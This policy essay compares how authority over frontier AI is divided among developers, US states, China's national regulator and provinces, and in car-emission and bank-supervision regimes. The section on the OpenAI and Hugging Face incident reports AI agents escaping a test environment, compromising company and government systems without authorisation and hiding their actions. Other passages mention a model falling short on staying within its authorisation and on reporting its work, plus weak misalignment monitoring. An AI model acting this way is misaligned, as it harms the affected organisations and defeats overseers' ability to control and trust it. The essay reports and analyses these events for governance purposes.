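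Developers sometimes withhold models over their own safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI withheld an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would work under pressure, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and was giving up only an improvement.

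These rules may not last long. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical in most of the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, firmly committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

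The smaller rules changed first. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. The next version of its framework extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, but few regulated companies can double a deadline after missing it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic also began to allow itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without similar ones.

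The main promise went in February 2026. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the second list that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay remains in two situations. Both involve a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress:

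- Anthropic has a clear lead, in which case it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead.
- Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, in which case Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither duty applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but the decision would be voluntary.

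Anthropic's defence is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious but less reassuring because any developer, even a careless one, can also justify a release by saying that its rivals would have released anyway.

Although Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct, it strengthened other parts of the policy by promising more disclosure. It now has to publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. In April the trust gained the power to order an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic handles California's law in separate documents, much as OpenAI does, so the state had no obvious say in these changes.

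### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day. Each can spend a month on safety tests or release immediately. A release is worth $100 million to its developer. If one developer releases while the other is testing, it takes $40 million of business from its rival. Every untested release also risks an accident that would turn customers and governments against both developers, at an expected cost of $30 million to each. The table gives each developer's result in millions of dollars.

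| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 110 |
| **A releases at once** | A 110, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

If B tests, A earns $110 million by releasing at once and $100 million by testing. If B releases at once, A earns $40 million by doing the same and $30 million by testing. In either case A earns $10 million more by skipping the tests, and so does B. Both therefore skip them and earn $40 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had tested. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, and both might regret it.

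These figures exclude harm to everyone else. Mengesha points out that caution invites free-riding, because whoever slows down bears the burden. That burden can be large. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without such a system could use that computing power for its products.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is meant to limit the damage. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The third condition is better than the critics might suggest, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting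 each other. It gives less protection against a rival with no such rule, since OpenAI could then lower its safeguards most of the way to that rival's level.

### What a fine or a shared rule would change

In this example, an expected fine of more than $10 million would make testing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the state caught every violation. The EU's maximum, $60 million for a company with revenue of $2 billion, would be enough if the company thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of paying it.

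A shared rule can work without a large fine. If neither company may release until both have finished their tests, neither can take $40 million from the other by going first. Skipping the tests would then add the risk of an accident without any gain, so both companies would test and earn $100 million. But someone still has to stop a company that ignores the rule, and the rule would not restrain a third developer outside it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a similar limit, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

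Developers compete again with every new model, so the states' threat to stop cooperating for good after one breach might work here too, without a regulator. With the figures above, the threat would deter a breach even if companies valued next round's earnings at only a seventh of this round's. But this calculation rests on the doubtful assumptions that each company can see whether the other did its tests and that there will always be a next round. If a model speeds up AI research enough to give its owner a permanent lead, the loser will have no chance to retaliate.

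Uncertainty about the danger adds to the difficulty. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers also disagree about where the dangerous thresholds lie. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers would file their plans for specified emergencies in advance, possibly with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would also help with Anthropic's promises, since the company's second duty applies only once it has strong evidence of its rivals' precautions.

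### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Companies may not know what their own models are doing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests left their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No person directed the individual steps, according to a brief by a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise.

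OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. Under the new system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

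The incident became public in late July. Soares reports that the EU's power to fine model developers took effect only days later, and that an association of small European technology firms described Europe's response as "silence". The Commission then sent developers formal questions, and the UN panel published its brief on 21 September. Neither body appears to have detected the incident before it became public.

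California may have known earlier, but its incident reports are confidential. The agents tried to hide some of what they had done, so the episode may well have met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. If California's 15-day reporting period began when engineers saw the traffic in May, the deadline passed before OpenAI understood what had happened. If it began with the audit, the state could not have expected a report before July. A reporting duty can't give officials early warning of an incident that the developer hasn't recognised.

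OpenAI's disclosure did some good by prompting Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, which it might never have done otherwise. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But companies still disclose such incidents at very different speeds. KBC reports that OpenAI's models also accessed Australian government websites and systems without permission in June, and that this did not become public until September.

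### Assessors inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
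|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Much of what employees can see | What falls within each group's agreed scope |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, without a company veto | Their own reports |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No |

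Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but METR's staff are there only with Anthropic's permission, while bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders. Unlike the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the US regulator's behalf, METR's staff cannot approve or reject a model. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

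An assessor without a veto can still influence a release if the company expects an embarrassing report. That influence depends heavily on when the report is published. If an assessor agreed to OpenAI's request to delay its report by two months, customers might read about a weakness long after they had started using the model.

The formal outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a similar problem. The chief executive and the officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive more than five weeks after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board sees the report, but its own executives would still make the first decision. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that can automate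 AI research and Anthropic has redacted important information. In other cases Anthropic can choose whether to have one, unless the trust asks for it.

METR now works inside two rival developers. Each developer in the payoff table would find it easier to test its model if it knew that the other was doing so, and METR could give both that assurance if its confidentiality agreements allowed it. Neither company has emphasised this possible benefit. But a mistake in METR's methods could also affect judgements about both companies. OpenAI's choice of four assessors reduces this danger, as long as their agreed scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another has missed.

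### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

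That conclusion is reassuring, but it will not hold for long because limits on ability disappear as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Under Anthropic's own policy, a developer can rely heavily on its models' limitations while the danger is merely plausible, but should provide more evidence about monitoring and the models' behaviour as the danger becomes harder to rule out.

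METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument so far for giving assessors access to unpublished evidence, since a careful outsider with only the published report would have reached too favourable a view. Yet Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to delay a model because of such a finding. The chief executive and the officer can disagree with the review and proceed.

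### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei wants the law to go further than his company's policy. In September he called for a slower pace of improvement in frontier models. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the legislation would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

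The plan contains both remedies from the two-developer example. A government that can block training is the outside enforcer, and the waiting period is the shared rule. The waiting period seems to apply to a developer's own use of the model, so it might not delay sales. But it would be hard to enforce from outside, because nobody beyond the company can see which model its researchers are using. The evaluators would therefore be essential.

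David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some merit. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gives evaluators access, so a law requiring both would burden it less than it would a newcomer. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would welcome rules that kept competitors out.

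The waiting period is hard to explain this way because it would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, while those behind it used the time to catch up. In its policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Such a request is easy to make, but Congress could hold the company to it by applying the duties only to the most capable models.

Large developers could also gain from a good rule, as with OpenAI's compulsory test, so their support for the plan is weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be a law that let developers choose which evaluators to admit, or one that imposed the same costs on a start-up whose models were far from the frontier as on a large developer.

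## China's central filing system and provincial offices

A Chinese developer needs a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it can release a chatbot to the public. It must apply through the cyberspace office of its own province, and a service that fails the government's tests does not launch. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can usually decide for themselves whether to release a chatbot, and US testers need a developer's consent.

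The legal basis for the filing system is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other national agencies, including the police ministry. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which probably includes almost every general chatbot.

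The algorithm filing is a separate, older duty under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). A company has until ten working days after launch to complete it, whereas the model filing comes before launch. The Interim Measures do not describe the model filing procedure, so regulators seem to have built it on Article 17 through their own forms and notices. Although it is called a filing, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau describes it as an admission procedure.

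### One application on its way to Beijing

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the steps for a Guangzhou company that has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. The company first contacts the Guangdong provincial office and collects the form. Its own staff then assess the model and write a security report. They also prepare the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

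The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so officials can see how much of the chatbot's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it finds a problem, the company must correct the documents or change the model, then resubmit. Once the office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and runs its own technical evaluation. The CAC then either issues a filing number or rejects the application, in which case the company must start again.

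Mercedes-Benz took this route with a voice assistant for its cars. Beijing's officials recommended the application and several national authorities reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). A foreign developer would find it much harder to serve Chinese users directly from abroad. Article 20 lets the CAC have such a service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. In *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises most foreign companies to have a Chinese subsidiary use a Chinese model that already has a filing.

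Beijing says that one-on-one guidance has cut its average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple may have waited much longer. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) dates the filing of Apple Intelligence to 8 July 2026, but the filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, Apple waited almost thirteen months.

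### Registration for services built on an approved model

If another Guangzhou company builds a homework helper that calls the approved chatbot's model through an API, it can usually register with the provincial office instead of filing nationally. It still submits documents and test accounts, but not a security assessment report. Once the helper is online, the company must display the underlying model's name and number.

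| Date | Services with a national filing | Applications with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier ones come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). ABC Color cautions that the totals count services, not models or companies, so they don't mean that China has anywhere near 1,245 frontier models.

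In 2025 the CAC completed 446 filings, while local offices registered 330 applications. In the first ten months of 2026 the totals were 497 and 520. Local offices now approve more services than the CAC does, but they approve only services built on models the CAC has already approved.

The boundary between the two procedures is not very clear. Mercedes-Benz's assistant runs on a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but still went through national filing. Officials also differ in how they describe what registered services must do. On 6 December the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau told companies that build on a filed model to complete their own registration and security assessment, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). Guangzhou's guide does not require them to submit an assessment report. Both can be right if companies must carry out an assessment but need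 not submit it. However, a start-up that read only the guide could easily skip the assessment.

### What provinces do for the centre and what they decide

Provincial offices mostly carry out national policy. During a national campaign against AI misuse, Shanghai's office directed 15 large platforms to remove banned material, and by June 2025 platforms in the city had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Provincial offices also receive incident reports. Most network operators must report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office within four hours, whereas California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. China's deadline is much shorter, but its national guidelines for generative AI concentrate on problems such as banned content and large data leaks rather than on models that evade their developers'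 control.

Provinces and cities have more freedom to decide how to help their AI companies. Shanghai offers vouchers to help pay for computing power, training data and access to other companies' models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). In July, Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote the industry, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

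This support can conflict with careful review. In January, Beijing's mayor told the city's legislature that Beijing led the country in registered models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). A city that treats approvals as an achievement has a reason to send weak applications to the central authorities. Beijing's one-on-one guidance may help companies fix real faults sooner, or it may mostly teach them how to pass the review.

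The CAC's second review limits the harm a lenient province could do through filings, but it adds little if national staff mostly trust the provincial results. Registration has no second review of the finished application, so a lenient province could do more harm there.

The central government promotes AI development as well as security. The Interim Measures give the two equal weight, and provincial "AI+" plans carry out a national growth policy. But the centre has sometimes tried to slow local governments down. In its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), it warned government agencies against adopting models indiscriminately and urged lower levels to use the same systems as their superiors.

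### Developers and the risks that filing misses

Under China's filing system, developers do not have the final decision on a public launch, but they still make most decisions about catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The national standard for assessing generative AI services covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. A model could pass on all 31 and still be capable of giving someone dangerously effective help in making a weapon.

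The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework recognises the dangers of weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. A national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre updated it in September 2025. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A revised version of these commitments, which five more companies signed in July 2025, added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields".

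The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It works much like the American developers' frameworks. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger precautions, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. They offer it as an example for developers to adopt, so nobody can enforce it against DeepSeek. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require such tests and to make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks.

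Two kinds of activity largely fall outside the filing system. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a developer could use a powerful unreleased model for its own research without filing. The measures also regulate services rather than models, so they may not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download. This would be a large gap, because a study cited in ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over the past year, ahead of 15.8% for American ones.

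### What the promised AI law would change

China still has no single AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had made a similar promise in July, but the November announcement added details, including safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, transition periods for companies, and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries. Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

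Life-cycle standards could close the gap for internal models, because they would apply during development as well as at launch. But "safety standards" may just mean longer lists of banned content, and "disclose" could mean a confidential report to officials or a public one. Wang also promised continued support for open development, which suggests that the law will not ban publishing weights. Nothing in the announcement would give provinces new powers.

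### Shared or delegated authority?

Authority is shared if the lower tier holds a power that the higher tier cannot take back on its own; otherwise it is delegated. A province can have a great deal of influence under either arrangement, so its influence does not show which one is in place.

Under Guangzhou's guide, a company has no way to take its application to the CAC if the provincial office refuses to forward it. In practice, each provincial office can therefore stop a local company's service before launch, which California cannot do.

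The Interim Measures do not guarantee the provinces a role. They mention neither provincial offices nor registration, and they give powers of inspection and suspension to "relevant" authorities without specifying the level of government. The CAC could presumably move all registration to Beijing with a new notice. Chinese provinces have no protection comparable to that of European governments, which voted in the Council before the AI Office took over some of their supervision, or American states, which can sue. The national legislature's standing committee can also annul local promotion regulations that conflict with national law.

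For filing and registration, then, this is delegation. Encroachment hardly arises, since the provinces hold these powers only on loan.

The CAC still has a practical reason to leave the work with provincial offices. In September and October it completed 133 filings, and local offices registered 224 applications. Had the CAC handled both, it would have made 357 approvals, nearly 2.7 times as many. It would also have lost the provincial tests that screen out poor applications before they reach Beijing. This reason holds only while testing takes a lot of staff. If automated tests became good enough, the CAC could do without the provincial offices and lose little.

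### Does central control prevent conflict or hide it?

Supporters of central control can point out that a company in Guangzhou needs one filing number rather than one from every province. It doesn't have to reconcile a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, or wonder which rules a court will uphold. If two provincial offices interpret a test differently, the CAC can settle the matter. On this view, China has avoided fragmentation because the CAC has final authority.

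Sceptics would answer that the disagreements continue out of public view. The CAC's notices announce approvals, not rejections, so outsiders can't tell how often it overrules a province. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that provincial testers do careful work or that the CAC approves their applications with little scrutiny.

The police inspections of 2026 partly support the sceptics. Local police, acting for the national bureau, checked models and services that already had filings or registrations. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, and over 200 services had not met cybersecurity classification requirements. One leading developer had relied entirely on a supplier to train its outsourced data labellers. The bureau warned that filing, which another agency runs, is "not proof of safety".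 But the findings are better evidence of weak compliance than of conflict between Beijing and the provinces, and the police may have checked things that filing was never meant to cover.

Central control probably prevents conflicts over what the rules are, but it seems less able to prevent conflicts over how strictly to apply them. Although provinces cannot openly resist the centre, one that wants more AI companies can shirk, in the terms of the earlier theory, by coaching applicants generously or inspecting them lightly without challenging a national rule.

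Little protects the present division of work between the CAC and the provinces. If a service that one province had registered helped criminals defraud thousands of people, the CAC could take over registration within days, and no province could stop it. Such an incident might end the provinces' role, but it would not threaten central control. Writing the provinces' role into the AI law would protect it a little more, because the CAC could no longer abolish it by notice.

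## Car emissions, bank supervision and aircraft certification

No division of authority over frontier AI has yet been tested by a serious accident, and few have outlasted the government that set them up. Three regimes in other fields have longer records. California has set its own car emission standards, with federal permission, since the 1960s. The countries of the euro area handed supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2014. The US aviation regulator has for decades let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft. These cases concern the boundaries between state and nation, nation and supranational body, and regulator and firm, respectively.

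### California's exception to a national ban

California began a statewide campaign against car pollution in 1957 and wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards in the 1960s. Carmakers feared that other states would follow with their own standards, so in 1967 Congress barred states from regulating the emissions of new vehicles, an example of what the AI debate calls a ceiling.

California's members of Congress negotiated an exception to the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The law lets the federal government waive the ban for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The state must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant the waiver unless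 it finds that the determination is arbitrary, that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with federal requirements on matters such as the time carmakers need to prepare.

With a waiver from the EPA, California has all three powers over new cars sold in the state. It writes the emissions standards, tests cars against them, and can block the sale of models that fail. But it has to ask the EPA for another waiver for each new set of standards.

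In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's car emission standards. They don't need the EPA's approval, but their standards must be identical to California's and they must give carmakers two years' notice. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

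If other states can copy California's emissions rule, it can become close to a national one. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year across the country, a cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of each, and making two versions costs an extra $70 million a year. California buys about a ninth of the country's new cars. If only California required the engine, making two versions would cost the carmaker about $81 million, less than the $100 million cost of putting the engine in every car. If states with 39.7% of the market required it, two versions would cost about $110 million, so the carmaker would put the cleaner engine in all its cars.

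For forty years, everyone had a reason to keep this arrangement. Carmakers faced at most two standards instead of fifty. California could deal with its smog, and the federal government could see how a device worked there before requiring it nationwide. For example, California required on-board diagnostic systems in 1988, two years before Congress did, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full.

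### The dispute over greenhouse gases

That refusal came in 2008, after California asked to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA reasoned that these gases spread evenly around the globe, so California's conditions were not extraordinary. A year later, under a new president, the agency decided that the test was whether California needed its vehicle programme as a whole, which it plainly did because of its smog. The second reading fits better with the law, which judges the state's standards "in the aggregate", but the first has some basis because Congress made the exception with local air pollution in mind.

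| Year | President | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bush | EPA refuses a greenhouse gas waiver |
| 2009 | Obama | EPA grants it |
| 2019 | Trump | EPA withdraws a later greenhouse gas waiver |
| 2022 | Biden | EPA restores that waiver |
| 2025 | Trump | Congress cancels three waivers |
| 2026 | Trump | EPA sends Congress six more |

A compromise settled the dispute for several years after 2009. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, the EPA agreed to grant a further waiver, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuit. But California had agreed on the condition that the federal standards kept their benefits, and in 2018 the EPA decided that those standards were too strict. California then announced that it would accept only the original ones, and the dispute resumed. The equivalence clause in California's AI law, SB 53, works in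 much the same way. Such a clause can spare companies a second set of rules only while both tiers of government want roughly the same rules.

The first Trump administration also attacked the standards under a statute separate from the waiver law. That statute forbids states to make rules "related to" fuel economy. A car that burns less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, so the federal road safety agency concluded that California's limits on carbon dioxide were fuel economy rules. The Biden administration dropped this interpretation, but the episode shows that a savings clause in one federal statute may not protect a state's rules from challenge under another.

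### Congress cancels the waivers

Until 2025 each side could expect to recover its losses after a change of president. The second Trump administration sought a more lasting result through the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress quickly cancel an agency's new rules. The Senate can debate a cancellation for at most ten hours and pass it by a simple majority. The agency then may not issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

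The EPA had always maintained that waivers were orders, each answering one state's request, and that the Congressional Review Act did not apply to them. But in February 2025 it sent three of them to Congress as rules. One would have let California effectively end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026). Both the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, and the Senate parliamentarian concluded that the waivers were not rules. Some senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so the Senate adopted a new interpretation of its procedure and then narrowly voted to cancel the waivers. President Trump signed the cancellations on 12 June.

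California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing among other things that the cancellations violated the separation of powers and principles of federalism, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. At a hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested but also that there was "some irregularity" in what Congress had done, as California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports. The court had not ruled on the merits by the summer of 2026.

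In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the one from 2009. Another two followed in July, covering ships at berth and harbour craft. If Congress overturns the June group, carmakers will face no federal or state greenhouse gas standards for tailpipes, according to *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026). The 1967 argument for a ceiling was that a national standard would replace many local ones. For greenhouse gases, the country would then have a ban on state rules but no national standard.

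This time California challenged the EPA instead of Congress, and did better. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to reverse its classification of the first four waivers as rules, and later that month she extended the order to the other two. She acknowledged that a court could not stop Congress from voting. The House had already scheduled its votes, and it passed the cancellations for ships by 216 to 211 and for harbour craft by 214 to 208, according to Random Lengths News' *Congress Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules* (2026). LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) reports that the Senate approved the cancellation for ships by 52 to 46 on 3 December. It now awaits the president's signature. The government has appealed against Howell's orders, arguing that she intruded on the authority of Congress, according to Goldberg's *Courts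 Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (2026).

The states seem to have a strong case against the EPA and a weaker one against Congress. The EPA called the waivers orders for decades and then called them rules, a change it needs to explain. But a resolution passed by both chambers and signed by the president looks very much like a law, and Congress could have taken the waivers away by an ordinary statute. The states' best answer is that an ordinary bill would have faced a filibuster in the Senate and probably failed.

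Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the administration has only a few weeks left to cancel more waivers this way. Democrats will not easily restore the waivers already lost, because that would take a court victory or a new law that the president would sign. Before 2025 the boundary moved back and forth with elections, but one side has now found a way to move it that the next election does not undo.

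### How AI laws differ from the waiver

SB 53 needs no waiver and remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it, whereas California cannot enforce a new car standard until the EPA grants one. State AI laws are therefore better protected than car standards against a hostile agency, but no better protected against a hostile Congress. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its ceiling intact, states would have no right to request an exception.

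California can also stop dealers from selling a car, a power SB 53 does not give it over AI models. Car standards set numerical limits for engines, while states that copy SB 53 are mostly copying a duty to disclose. But these states can change what they copy, as Illinois did by adding audits. The Clean Air Act does not let states change California's car standards when they adopt them.

### National supervisors and international banks

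European bank supervision also began with a bargain over differences between member countries, but here the members kept most of the authority. From the 1990s, a bank licensed in one EU country could open branches in all the others, and its home country's authority remained responsible for supervising it. EU law set minimum standards, while national authorities filled in the details, inspected the banks and could revoke their licences.

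Governments had good reasons to hold on to these powers. Banks lent to local companies and bought their own government's debt, and if a bank failed, its home country's taxpayers would pay for the rescue. It seemed reasonable that the government paying for a rescue should also supervise the bank. The same interests gave national supervisors a motive to go easy on large domestic banks, particularly when those banks competed with foreign ones.

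The financial crisis showed how badly national supervision worked for banks that operated across borders. In 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments rescued Fortis, a bank active in all three countries, by breaking it up largely along national lines. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a Europe-wide stress test that relied heavily on national supervisors, but it needed a rescue in October. In a currency union a weak bank can damage its government's finances, and a financially weak government can endanger its neighbours, so each country suffered from the others' lenient supervision. This is close to what Bednar calls burden-shifting.

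By June 2012 Spain could not easily afford to rescue its banks alone. Euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks, but only once a single supervisor existed. Countries such as Germany did not want to insure banks they could not check. The EU treaties already let governments give the ECB specific supervisory tasks by unanimous agreement, so any government could veto the transfer. Before taking charge, the ECB examined 130 banks and found 25 of them short of capital, by about €25 billion in total.

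### The ECB's step-in power

The new system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, started work on 4 November 2014. The ECB took over supervision of about 120 "significant" banking groups, which held more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. A bank usually counts as significant if it has assets of more than €30 billion, but it can also qualify through its importance to a national economy, its cross-border business or a request for European rescue money. National authorities continued to supervise the several thousand other banks, including many small German savings banks, which Germany had worked hard to keep under national supervision.

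| | Significant banks | Less significant banks |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | EU law and the national laws that carry it out | The same |
| Day-to-day inspection | Teams led by the ECB, with national staff | National authority, following the ECB's general instructions |
| Granting and withdrawing licences | ECB | ECB, normally on a proposal from the national authority |
| Can the ECB take over? | It is already in charge | Yes, at any time |

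The step-in power in the last row lets the ECB take over direct supervision of any smaller bank when it considers this necessary to apply high standards consistently. It must consult the national authority but doesn't need its consent. It can also act at that authority's request, as it did in 2019 with PNB Banka in Latvia. The ECB had declared the bank failing or likely to fail by August of that year.

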